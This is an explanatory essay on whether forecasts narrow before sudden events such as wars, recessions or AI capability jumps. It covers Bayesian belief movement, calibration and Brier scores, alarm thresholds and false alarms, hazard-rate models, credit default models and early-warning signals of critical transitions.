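# Does forecast uncertainty about discontinuous events narrow before they happen?

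## What it means for a forecast to narrow

Forecast uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that a forecaster still treats as possible. For many subjects, the spread shrinks as the date approaches. A forecast of tomorrow's rain has a narrower spread than a forecast of next week's. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts at 399 weather stations, found the same effect within a single day. Its noon forecasts were more concentrated for the hours just ahead than for later ones.

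A discontinuous event is a sudden break from the previous state or trend, such as an invasion, a revolution, the onset of a recession or a leap in what AI can do. These events are harder to forecast than rain because they are rare, which leaves forecasters few past cases to learn from, and because most have no scheduled date. Polls can converge before an election because everyone knows when it will happen, but the date of a coup is not announced. Forecasts might still narrow before such events, or the events might arrive while forecasts are wide or while forecasters are confident that nothing will happen.

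The answer matters to anyone who plans to wait for clearer signs before acting. An embassy that will evacuate when invasion looks likely needs it to look likely while the airport is still open. Governments and companies now make plans of this kind about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), presented early-warning frameworks as a possible way to ease the dilemma. Some of these frameworks trigger specific safety measures when new evidence of risk appears.

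How well it works to wait for evidence before acting depends on when the evidence comes, and people close to the subject disagree about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that such a belief would form in time and expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather.

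Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He concludes that the driver must stop the car, since slowing to 50 km/h would not remove the danger. This argument depends on the fog staying thick up to the edge. If it thins two hundred metres before the edge, a slower car can stop in time.

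### Event forecasts and date forecasts

Narrowing means something different for event forecasts and date forecasts. An event forecast is the probability that something happens by a fixed date, such as a 5% chance that one country invades another by 31 December. A date forecast is a probability distribution over when something will happen, such as a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2045. Every date forecast contains many event forecasts, such as the 25% chance by 2030 in this example, and people switch between the two forms without much thought.

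An event forecast narrows when its probability, p, moves towards 0 or 1. The usual measure of its uncertainty is p(1−p). *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this measure to test whether people change their minds rationally. Uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at 5% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. It is 0.0475 again at 95%, because the measure doesn't depend on which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

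In quiet years, the forecast of a rare event such as war is already narrow because the probability is near 0. If signs of war accumulate and the probability rises from 5% to 50%, the uncertainty, measured as variance, grows more than fivefold, even though the forecaster has learned a great deal and the forecast is more useful to its readers. To predict a war correctly, the forecast has to widen before it narrows again, or jump from near 0 to near 1.

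An event forecast can also narrow because its deadline gets closer. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting each year until it erupts. Five years before the deadline, the chance of an eruption by then is 41%. If the volcano still hasn't erupted with one year left, the chance is 10%, and the uncertainty has fallen from 0.24 to 0.09. The forecaster knows nothing new about the volcano's future, and a date forecast for the next eruption would be as wide as before.

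A date forecast narrows when the range of plausible dates shrinks. A convenient measure is the middle-half range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the distribution. The forecaster gives the event an even chance of falling inside this range, a one-in-four chance of coming earlier and a one-in-four chance of coming later or never. The date forecast above has a 15-year middle-half range, from 2030 to 2045. If the forecaster later revises it to 2032 to 2036, the range has narrowed to four years.

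Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a more common measure of spread than the middle-half range, and Augenblick and Rabin use it for beliefs about quantities. It works poorly for dates, because the variance is not finite if a forecaster sees any chance that the event never happens. The middle-half range can still be calculated as long as the forecaster gives the event at least a 75% chance of happening eventually. But its width doesn't reflect shifts to earlier or later dates. A forecaster who moves from 2040–2050 to 2028–2038 has made an important change, yet both ranges are ten years wide.

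### Narrow forecasts that are wrong

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right. If Ann's middle-half range for an event is 2030 to 2033 and Ben's is 2028 to 2045, Ann's forecast is sharper, even if the event comes in 2041, outside her range and inside his. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so we can compare the two before the event happens.

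A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). Out of 200 events given a 10% probability, about 20 should happen. If 60 do, the forecaster was too confident that they wouldn't happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see 5% events happen one time in twenty. This makes it hard to say after a single war or AI breakthrough whether the people who gave it 5% had made a mistake.

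A forecaster can be calibrated without using any current information. Gneiting and colleagues describe a "climatological" forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day. In their simulation, this forecaster passes a standard calibration check just as well as an ideal forecaster who takes the day's conditions into account, although the climatological forecasts have twice the variance. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. For rare events, however, even forecasts that are both calibrated and narrow can be uninformative. Suppose one country in a hundred goes to war each year, and a forecaster gives every country a 1% chance of war every year. These forecasts are calibrated, and their uncertainty, measured by p(1−p), is only 0.0099, but they don't help identify which country is about to be attacked.

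The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if nothing happens and 0.9025 if the event occurs. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Suppose that on the eve of an invasion, Ann gives it a 2% chance and Ben gives it 40%. Ann's forecast is much sharper, with an uncertainty of 0.0196 against Ben's 0.24. When the invasion happens, Ann scores 0.96 and Ben scores 0.36.

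The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything except their real opinion. The original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version now usual for yes-or-no events. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, or about 0.1 on today's scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21. Brier also tabulated 85 forecasts by the stated chance of rain, and found that it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given 80% or more.

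The 0.21 equals 0.3 × 0.7. In general, a calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score of p(1−p) from a forecast of p. At 5%, the score is 0.9025 one time in twenty and 0.0025 the other nineteen times, which averages 0.0475. For calibrated forecasters, a narrower forecast is therefore a better one. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves more generally that when forecasts are calibrated in a strict sense, getting the best score and being as sharp as possible are the same goal. Without calibration this no longer holds, as in Ann's case. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) repeats the old advice from weather forecasting to get calibration right before worrying about sharpness.

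### Lead time and false alarms

A forecast probability becomes a warning when it reaches the alarm threshold, the probability at which someone has decided in advance to act. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event. A false alarm is a forecast that crosses the threshold but is not followed by an event.

Suppose the probability of an invasion stays at 5% for months, rises to 30% twenty days before the attack, and reaches 90% one day before. A government with an alarm threshold of 30% has twenty days of lead time, and a government that waits for 90% has one day. The forecast's uncertainty, measured as p(1−p), rises from 0.0475 to 0.21 and then falls to 0.09. The day before the attack, it is still almost twice what it was in the quiet months.

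A low threshold gives more lead time but also more false alarms. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts as an example in its guide to checking forecasts. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days. It rains on 82 of them, and the other 38 are false alarms. Another 23 rainy days come without a warning. So the forecaster catches 78% of the rainy days, and about a third of the warnings are false.

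That is tolerable for rain, which falls on 105 days of the invented year. But if the event struck one day in a thousand, the same forecaster, who catches 78% of events and gives a false warning on 15% of uneventful days, would produce nearly 190 false alarms for every correct warning. Even so, a low threshold for warning can be sensible. The working group's example is fog at airports, where missing the event is so serious that forecasters may deliberately predict it too often. If an evacuation costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%.

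### Three questions that people run together

People who ask whether the future becomes clearer as an event approaches may be asking whether uncertainty falls on average, whether it falls before the events that do happen, or whether it falls early enough to act on. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

Uncertainty can fall on average and still rise before the event every time the event happens, as an example from Augenblick and Rabin shows. Someone watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both come up heads. At the start the chance is 25% and the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, both drop to 0. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and the uncertainty rises to 0.25. The two results are equally likely, so the average uncertainty after one toss falls to 0.125, as it must fall for any rational forecaster who keeps learning.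 But whenever both tosses come up heads, the uncertainty rises after the first toss and disappears only with the second, which is the event itself.

Most of the average fall in uncertainty can come from cases where a possible event turns out not to be coming. This helps someone deciding whether to relax, but not someone who needs notice of the wars and breakthroughs that do occur. Even a forecast that moves firmly to the right answer beforehand may do so too late, like the jump to 90% on the day before the invasion. How much lead time is enough depends on the response, since moving embassy staff takes days and passing a law takes months or years.

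Probability theory shows how a rational forecaster's uncertainty must behave on average, and models of timing show which sorts of event could have warning signs, but neither can show how well people actually forecast. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets provide dated probabilities for events that happened and events that did not, so researchers can check calibration and count false alarms. However, these records are subject to selection bias, because people usually write a question once somebody already suspects that something may happen.

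Surveys of economic forecasters and the prices of government bonds go back much further. They show what professionals and investors expected before recessions and wars, though bond prices also reflect much besides the chance of war. Early-warning systems for earthquakes, storms and civil conflict give the most direct figures on lead time and false alarms, for hazards that people have watched for decades. Case histories of surprise attacks and revolutions show which signs were present and why people discounted them, but historians pick these cases because the event happened, so they cannot show how often similar signs came to nothing. Forecasts that people made before past AI advances are the closest match to the question of a future capability jump, meaning an AI advance well ahead of what the recent trend or prevailing forecasts implied. But there are few such forecasts, and many concern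 scores on particular tests, which can jump without much changing outside the test.

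## How a rational forecaster's probability moves before an event

A rational forecaster's probability for tomorrow must, on average, equal their probability today. Suppose Ann gives an invasion a 5% chance and knows that a satellite will photograph the border tomorrow. She sees a one-in-four chance that the photograph will show troops massing, which would raise her forecast to 20%, and a three-in-four chance that it will show an empty road, which would lower it to 0. Her average forecast for tomorrow is ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 0 = 5%, the same as today's. If the average were 8%, she should already forecast 8% today.

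Sheffield's lecture slides, *Martingales and risk neutral probability*, state the property that defines a martingale in terms of prices: "Given all I know today, expected price tomorrow is the price today." The same holds for the probabilities of anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

The property rules out expected drift, but a rational forecast can still move the same way nearly every time. The volcano with a 10% chance of erupting each year has a 41% chance of erupting within five years. If the first year is quiet, which has a 90% chance, the forecast for the remaining four years falls to 34%. If the volcano erupts, the forecast jumps to 100%. The expected forecast after one year is therefore 0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 41%, the same as at the start.

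The balance also disappears if we look only at events that happened. A historian who collects forecasts made before wars will find that they tended to rise, because the collection leaves out crises in which forecasts rose and then fell back.

### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin use the martingale property to work out how much a rational forecast should move in total. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, so a forecast that goes from 5% to 20% and then to 60% has moved 0.15² + 0.40² = 0.1825. They show that over any period, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1−p) for a forecast probability p.

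To prove this, let p be Ann's forecast today and q her forecast tomorrow. The movement is (q−p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1−p) − q(1−q). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p−1)(p−q). Ann knows p today, so 2p−1 is fixed. Since q equals p on average, the difference averages zero. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are therefore equal on average over one day, and adding up the days gives the same result for any period.

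Uncertainty is 0 once the question is resolved, so the expected movement from start to finish (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) must equal the starting uncertainty, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a 5% forecast. This is true however the news arrives. If Ann learns nothing until the day itself, her forecast drops to 0 with 95% probability and jumps to 100% with 5% probability, and the expected movement is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. If she received weekly photographs instead, the expected total would be the same, but in smaller steps. Both patterns are rational, so we can't use the identity to predict whether an event will come with a warning.

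A version of the identity holds for date forecasts. Ann can split her forecast into boxes such as "2027", "2028" and "never", and add up the squared changes over all the boxes. The expected total equals the expected fall in the sum of p(1−p) over the boxes. No such limit applies to movements in a single expected date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster can be very likely to produce any sequence of expected values, if an unlikely but extreme possibility balances it. So a forecaster whose expected date swings from 2035 to 2060 and back has not necessarily made a mistake. But a rational forecaster's probability of "by 2035" would swing between 1% and 99% ten times in fewer than 3% of cases.

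### Following 240 questions

Suppose Ann forecasts 240 unlikely events and starts each at 5%. After the first round of news, 60 of the forecasts rise to 20% and the other 180 fall to 0%. After the second round, 20 of those 60 forecasts rise to 60% and the other 40 fall to 0%. Of those 20 events, 12 happen. Ann is calibrated at every stage, since 12 is 5% of 240, 20% of 60 and 60% of 20.

The average movement is 0.0075 in the first round, 0.02 in the second and 0.02 when the events happen or fail to happen. These add up to 0.0475, the starting uncertainty. The average uncertainty falls by the same amounts, but it changes differently for the 12 events that happen.

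| Stage | Forecasts above 0 | Average uncertainty, all 240 | The 12 that happen | The 228 that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 at 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| After the first news | 60 at 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.034 |
| After the second news | 20 at 60% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| At resolution | 12 at 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before each of the 12 events, uncertainty rises to five times its starting value and then suddenly disappears. As with the two coin tosses, average uncertainty falls beforehand mostly because Ann rules out events that will not happen.

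Good warning of an unlikely event therefore raises uncertainty at first. If a forecast of an unlikely event stays narrow right up to the event, it has given no warning. Once the probability passes 50%, further warning narrows the forecast, but in Ann's case most of the narrowing comes when the event happens.

The identity also gives the average amount of warning to expect. When a rational forecast is q, the event happens with probability q, so high forecasts are more common before events that happen than among forecasts in general. The average forecast before events that happen therefore equals the starting probability plus the ratio of the expected movement so far to the starting probability. For Ann, this average is 0.05 + 0.0075/0.05 = 20% after the first news and 0.05 + 0.0275/0.05 = 60% after the second.

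The formula also gives the movement needed for a given amount of warning. If events that start at 5% are to average 50% just before they happen, forecasts across all the questions must already have moved by 0.0225, nearly half of the 0.0475 available. This means earlier news must remove nearly half of the uncertainty about which events will happen. If it removes only a tenth, the average forecast just before an event will be 14.5%.

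### How often an alarm can sound

The martingale property also limits how often a rational forecast can reach an alarm threshold. If a forecast starts at probability p and rises to the threshold a, the event then has probability a of happening. The probability that the forecast reaches a and the event then happens is therefore a times the probability of reaching a. This product cannot exceed p, the starting probability that the event happens, so the forecast reaches the threshold with probability at most p/a.

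Of forecasts that start at 5%, at most a quarter can ever reach 20%, at most a tenth can reach 50%, and at most a twelfth can reach 60%. Ann's forecasts match the 20% and 60% limits exactly, with 60 of 240 reaching 20% and 20 of 240 reaching 60%, because her forecast reached both levels before every event. If it had jumped straight from 5% or less to 100% for three of the 12 events, fewer forecasts would have reached 20% or 60% beforehand.

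When an alarm sounds at a probability of exactly a, the chance that it is false is 1−a. Of Ann's 60 alarms at 20%, 48 are false, and of her 20 alarms at 60%, 8 are false. Better information can make the alarm sound earlier or catch more of the events, but it cannot lower the share of false alarms unless it carries the forecast past the threshold in one step. If a warning service sounds its alarm at 20% and is right half the time, either it received very strong news each time or its probabilities were too low.

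Good forecasting and good decisions can therefore produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, evacuating was worthwhile at any probability above 5%. An embassy that evacuates as soon as the forecast reaches, say, 6% is right to do so, even though about 94% of its evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. However, staff and ministers may stop responding after repeated false alarms.

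Ordinary calibration does not guarantee the p/a limit. For example, a forecaster might start at 50% and get a daily clue that points the right way 75% of the time. If they use only the latest clue, they will say 75% or 25% every day. Augenblick and Rabin point out that forecasters of this type are calibrated, and here events do happen on 75% of the occasions when the forecast is 75%. But given enough days, the forecast will reach 75% at some point on nearly every question, whereas a forecaster who remembers the earlier clues will reach it on at most two thirds of questions. The limit requires calibration at the moment when the forecast first reaches the alarm level, and a check that pools all the forecasts does not test this.

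### How real forecasters depart from the rule

Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which is about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. Few people change their minds that much, so one question is rarely enough to show that a forecaster is irrational.

A forecast that moves too little is even harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin's example is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If the risk of a gaffe is spread evenly over many days and adds up to 50%, his chance of winning rises gradually from 50% to 100% as days pass without one, with almost no movement by their measure. Half of all such campaigns will follow this pattern. A slow, steady rise in the forecast before a single war might mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly, but it might also be rational.

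Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty becomes informative over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 forecasts of 291 events by 3,408 forecasters in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014. The organisers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni lists, encouraged them to update their forecasts, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Random error probably doesn't explain the excess, since it would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a belief of 50%. Some forecasters also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

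Since the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty is (2p−1)(p−q), excess movement means that forecasts tended to move back towards 50%. The volunteers' forecasts were, on average, too extreme. They may have given too little chance to events that then happened, or too much to events that didn't, and the total does not separate the two. The underlying error may be small. In a simulation, Augenblick and Rabin found that a forecaster who gives their previous belief 95% of its proper weight at each update will move 14% too much.

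Forecasts from other sources came closer to satisfying the identity. FanGraphs, a baseball website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from the results of past games in similar situations. Its forecasts moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much over about 286,000 sporting events, or 1.2% too much excluding the smallest trades.

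Betfair prices moved too much early in a match and too little near the end, a pattern the average does not show. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain this by supposing that people know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate but are unsure how strong the news is. In this account, people treat the news as closer to medium strength than it is, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

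Their first experiment tested this with 500 online participants. A computer randomly picked one of two decks of cards, a green one with more cards of one suit and a purple one with more of the other, and showed the participant one card from it. The participant then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that the card was sometimes almost worthless as evidence and sometimes nearly decisive. They measured the strength of this evidence by the logarithm of the factor by which the card should multiply the odds, p/(1−p).

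Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Someone who should have moved from 50% to 51% moved to about 52%, and someone who should have moved to 95% stopped at about 88%. Participants switched from overreacting to underreacting at cards that should have moved them to about 64%. According to Augenblick and colleagues, similar earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction because they had not used weak enough evidence. When a card carried no information, 96% of participants correctly answered 50%, so their overreaction to weak cards was not simply reluctance to stay at 50%.

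A second experiment, with another 500 people, repeated the result with starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%. In a third, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot, and the researchers compared their answers with a model fitted to past games. An early basket is weak evidence of who will win, but the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it.

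The researchers then looked at markets, where nobody knows the right probability but the movement identity still applies. They divided each event into 24 periods and compared movement with the fall in uncertainty in each. In a rational market, each extra unit of uncertainty reduction should come with one extra unit of movement. On Betfair, it came with 0.81 to 0.95 units, depending on the sport.

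They did the same for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices imply a probability for each range the index might end up in on a fixed future date. The sample covered 955 such dates between 1996 and 2018. Months ahead, the implied probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty barely fell. In roughly the last ten trading days, uncertainty fell faster than the probabilities moved. An extra unit of uncertainty reduction came with 0.68 units of movement, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk.

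The card experiment can illustrate how this might affect a warning. Researchers fitted a simple formula to its results, in which people perceive evidence of strength S as having strength 0.88 × S^0.76. Suppose Ann reacts this way to the two rounds of news before one of her 12 events. Her forecast rises from 5% to 15% and then 42%, instead of to 20% and then 60%. A government that raises an alarm at 20% would do so one round late, and one that raises an alarm at 60% would not do so before the event. This is only an illustration, because none of the experiments started from a probability as low as 5%.

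The opposite error, overreacting to rumours and minor incidents, matters further from the event. When the alarm threshold a is low, this error makes the share of false alarms exceed 1−a, and people may have stopped believing the alarms by the time strong evidence arrives. Both errors make forecasts less useful to someone who has to act, and both can occur even when forecasts move about the right amount in total.

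It is less clear how far these results apply to wars and breakthroughs. Football matches and options contracts end at a known time, and evidence about them generally gets stronger as it approaches. The date of a coup is unknown, so forecasters can't tell in advance which weeks will be the last ones before it. Other experiments also suggest that whether people underreact or overreact to information depends on the task. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact to a signal when they infer the current state from it, but overreact to the same kind of signal when they forecast future outcomes. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction in complex environments, which would include most international crises.

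The explanation from Augenblick and colleagues also assumes that people know whether a piece of news makes an event more or less likely. A basket always helps the team that scores it, but troops near a border may be preparing an invasion, taking part in an exercise or trying to frighten a government into concessions. When people are unsure which way to update, the researchers expect them to stay close to their previous belief and react too little.

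## Which kinds of event can be seen coming

The movement identity fixes how much rational forecasts move in total, but not when they move. How much of the movement comes early enough to warn of an event depends on the process that causes the event and on how much of it the forecaster can see. Four simple models of timing cover the main possibilities. All four use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

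### Four models of timing

The simplest model has a constant hazard rate. If the rate is h per year, the probability that t years pass without the event is e^(−ht). At h = 0.1, which is close to the volcano in the earlier examples, the median wait is ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 years, and the middle half of waits fall between 2.9 and 13.9 years. The forecast for the remaining wait is the same after ten quiet years, and on the day before the eruption. No forecaster can do better in this model, because nothing that happens before the eruption gives any information about its date.

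Forecasters rarely know the hazard rate. Suppose Ann studies a volcano with no written history. She describes her uncertainty about its hazard rate with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown positive numbers, with a shape of 2 and an inverse scale of 10 years. This is roughly what someone would believe after seeing two eruptions in ten years. Her probability of no eruption for t years is (10/(10+t))², which gives a median wait of 4.1 years. Each quiet year is evidence that the hazard rate is low. After ten of them, the 10s in the formula become 20s, and the median wait doubles to 8.3 years. Ann is reasoning correctly, but the longer the volcano stays quiet, the less likely she thinks it is to erupt in the next year.

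More data would narrow Ann's forecast only a little. If she finds 100 years of records from volcanoes with the same hazard rate, and they contain 15 eruptions, her middle-half range narrows from 1.5–10 years to 1.9–9.3 years. Even if she knew the hazard rate exactly, her forecast would be that of the constant-hazard model.

Forecasts narrow when something measurable builds up to a known threshold, such as water rising behind a dam. Suppose the water has d units left to rise, it rises v units a year on average, and the change over one year has a standard deviation of σ. The expected wait is d/v, with a standard deviation of σ√d/v^1.5. If v and σ are both 1, the standard deviation is 3.2 years when the water is ten units from the top and 1 year when it is one unit away.

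The chance of a flood within the next year is 3.6% when the flood is three units away, 23% at two units and 67% at one unit. A town that raises an alarm at 20% would therefore get about two years' warning on average. But the forecast narrows more slowly than the distance shrinks, so its standard deviation grows relative to the expected wait, from a third of it at ten units to equal to it at one unit.

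The opposite problem arises when forecasters can see progress but not the threshold. Häggström's driver in the fog has a working speedometer but can't see the edge of the canyon. Suppose the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 units of road and the car covers one unit a year. At the start, the median wait is ten years. If the edge is at eight units, then on the day before the fall the driver knows only that it is somewhere in the remaining 12 units, so the median wait is still six years.

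The driver's forecast narrows a little, but only because the edge cannot be more than 20 units away. If the edge were equally likely to be in each further unit, however far the car had come, the hazard rate would be constant and the forecast would never narrow. In general, the hazard rate is the car's speed multiplied by the chance per unit of distance that the edge is at the car's position, given that the car has not passed it yet. Halving the speed therefore halves the hazard rate per year, but it doesn't change the chance of going over the edge in the next unit of road.

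| Model | Middle-half range of the wait, at the start | Middle-half range, later | Chance of the event within a year, at the start and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 2.9 to 13.9 years | 2.9 to 13.9 years, the day before the event | 9.5%, then 9.5% |
| Unknown hazard rate | 1.5 to 10 years | 3.1 to 20 years, after ten quiet years | 17%, then 9% |
| Known threshold | 7.7 to 11.8 years, at ten units | 0.4 to 1.2 years, at one unit | almost 0, then 67% |
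| Hidden threshold | 5 to 15 years | 3 to 9 years, the day before the event | 5%, then 8% |

### Predictable and inaccessible times

Mathematicians call a random time predictable if a series of earlier moments closes in on it and an observer can recognise each of these moments when it arrives. For the flood, they could be the moments when the water first comes within 1 unit of the top of the dam, then 0.1 units, then 0.01. A random time is totally inaccessible if every such series has zero probability of closing in on it. *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) takes this definition from earlier work. An eruption with a constant hazard rate is totally inaccessible, because whatever countdown Ann sets up, the chance that it ends exactly when the volcano erupts is zero.

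A predictable event may still leave very little lead time, because the definition only requires some warning before the event, and the first useful warning may come just an hour ahead. In an intermediate case, the date is known but the outcome is not. When an ultimatum expires at midnight, for example, everyone knows when war may begin, but not whether it will. *Dynamic Defaultable Term Structure Modelling beyond the Intensity Paradigm* (2014) calls foreseeable moments at which the event has a positive probability of happening "risky times".

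Whether an event is predictable also depends on what the observer knows. According to *From the decompositions of a stopping time to risk premium decompositions* (2009), a time that is predictable for one observer can be totally inaccessible for another who has less information. Researchers have studied this in most detail for companies that default on their debts.

### Defaults that surprise investors but not managers

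Researchers use two types of model for credit risk, the risk that a borrower will not repay. In a structural model, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls to a threshold. A reduced-form model gives the company a hazard rate and does not explain what causes the default. According to *An Information-Based Framework for Asset Pricing* (2008), in most reduced-form models the hazard adds up over time, and the company defaults when the total reaches a hidden threshold drawn at random.

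Duffie and Lando connected the two types. In their model, a company's assets fluctuate randomly. The owners always know the assets' value and close the company when it falls too low to make continuing worthwhile. In their numerical example, assets start at 100 and the owners close the company at 78. Bond investors know this threshold, but they see the assets only through periodic accounts that contain errors. Suppose an exact report put the assets at 86.3 a year ago, and the latest report gives the same figure. The chance of default within a year is 2.9% if the latest report is also exact, but 6.7% if reports have a typical error of 10%, because the true value may already be close to 78.

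The difference is much larger over short periods. Investors who know that the assets are worth 86.3 can be almost certain that the value won't fall to 78 within a month. In the example, the chance is less than one in a billion, compared with about 0.4% with noisy accounts.

Duffie and Lando show that noisy accounts give default a hazard rate. The rate depends on the curve showing how likely investors think each possible value of the company's assets is. It equals ½σ² times the slope of this curve at the default threshold, where σ is the volatility of the assets. The curve has zero height at the threshold because the company has not defaulted, so a steeper slope means more probability just above the threshold, where a small fall in the assets would cause default. In the example, the hazard rate is about 4% a year. If the accounts were exact, there would be no hazard rate, because as the period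 considered got shorter, the chance of default would shrink much faster than the period.

Bond prices fit this account. If investors could see a firm's assets exactly, the price of its bonds would fall smoothly towards their post-default value as default approached. Duffie and Lando point out that prices often drop steeply around the time of default, which suggests that the default came partly as a surprise.

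Jarrow and Protter conclude in *Structural versus Reduced-Form Models* that the two types of model differ in whose information they assume. Structural models assume the manager's complete knowledge of the company's assets and debts, which usually makes default predictable, while reduced-form models assume the market's more limited knowledge, which usually makes default inaccessible. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* derives the same distinction without adding noise to the market's information.

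The same reasoning applies to an invasion. Its planners may know the date, while foreign governments have to estimate something like a hazard rate from troop movements. Better intelligence can give those governments useful warning, as better accounts would for the bond investors. No further information would improve the forecast for the constant-hazard volcano.

### Critical slowing down

When nobody knows where a threshold is, there may still be signs that it is close. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence for such signs in lakes, fisheries, the ancient climate and the human brain. It compares these systems to a ball in a bowl. Far from the threshold, the bowl is steep, and the ball rolls back quickly when something knocks it. As conditions worsen, the bowl gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return, which is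 called critical slowing down.

When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, both the autocorrelation and the variance of its measurements should rise. In a simple model, a fraction a of any deviation from normal remains after each interval, and a new random shock with variance s² is added. Slower recovery means a larger a, which is also the autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance of the deviations is s²/(1−a²), which is 1.3 times s² when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9 and 50 times when a is 0.99. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population. When they raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, closer to the point of collapse, the autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

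If these signs were reliable, they could make a hidden threshold more like a known one. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, in which autocorrelation rose before every one. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports the best-known field test, in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

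Even when the warning signs are present, Scheffer and colleagues expect the moment of a transition to remain hard to predict, because random shocks often trigger it before the system reaches the threshold.

### Collapses that happen by chance

Critical slowing down requires a gradual approach to a threshold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes two other ways for a system to tip. Random noise can push it out of a stable state that has not weakened, or conditions can change too fast for it to keep up, even though it would have coped with the same change at a slower pace.

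They produced all three types in one simple model of the Earth's temperature. In the noise case, they kept every parameter fixed, so there was no loss of stability to detect. In the speed case, they changed the relation between temperature and the amount of sunlight the planet reflects. The temperature recovered when they made the change at a rate of 0.18 per year, but ran away at 0.19. They conclude that we have no reason to expect the usual signs before tipping caused by noise or speed, although similar methods may predict some simple cases of the speed type. They agree with earlier researchers that tipping caused by noise is "intrinsically unpredictable".

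Warning signs can appear to precede a collapse even when noise caused it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept birth and death rates the same over time at each population size, so every collapse happened by chance. They then measured variance and autocorrelation before each collapse in 266 runs that collapsed. Both tended to rise, and did so far more often than in a random sample of all the runs.

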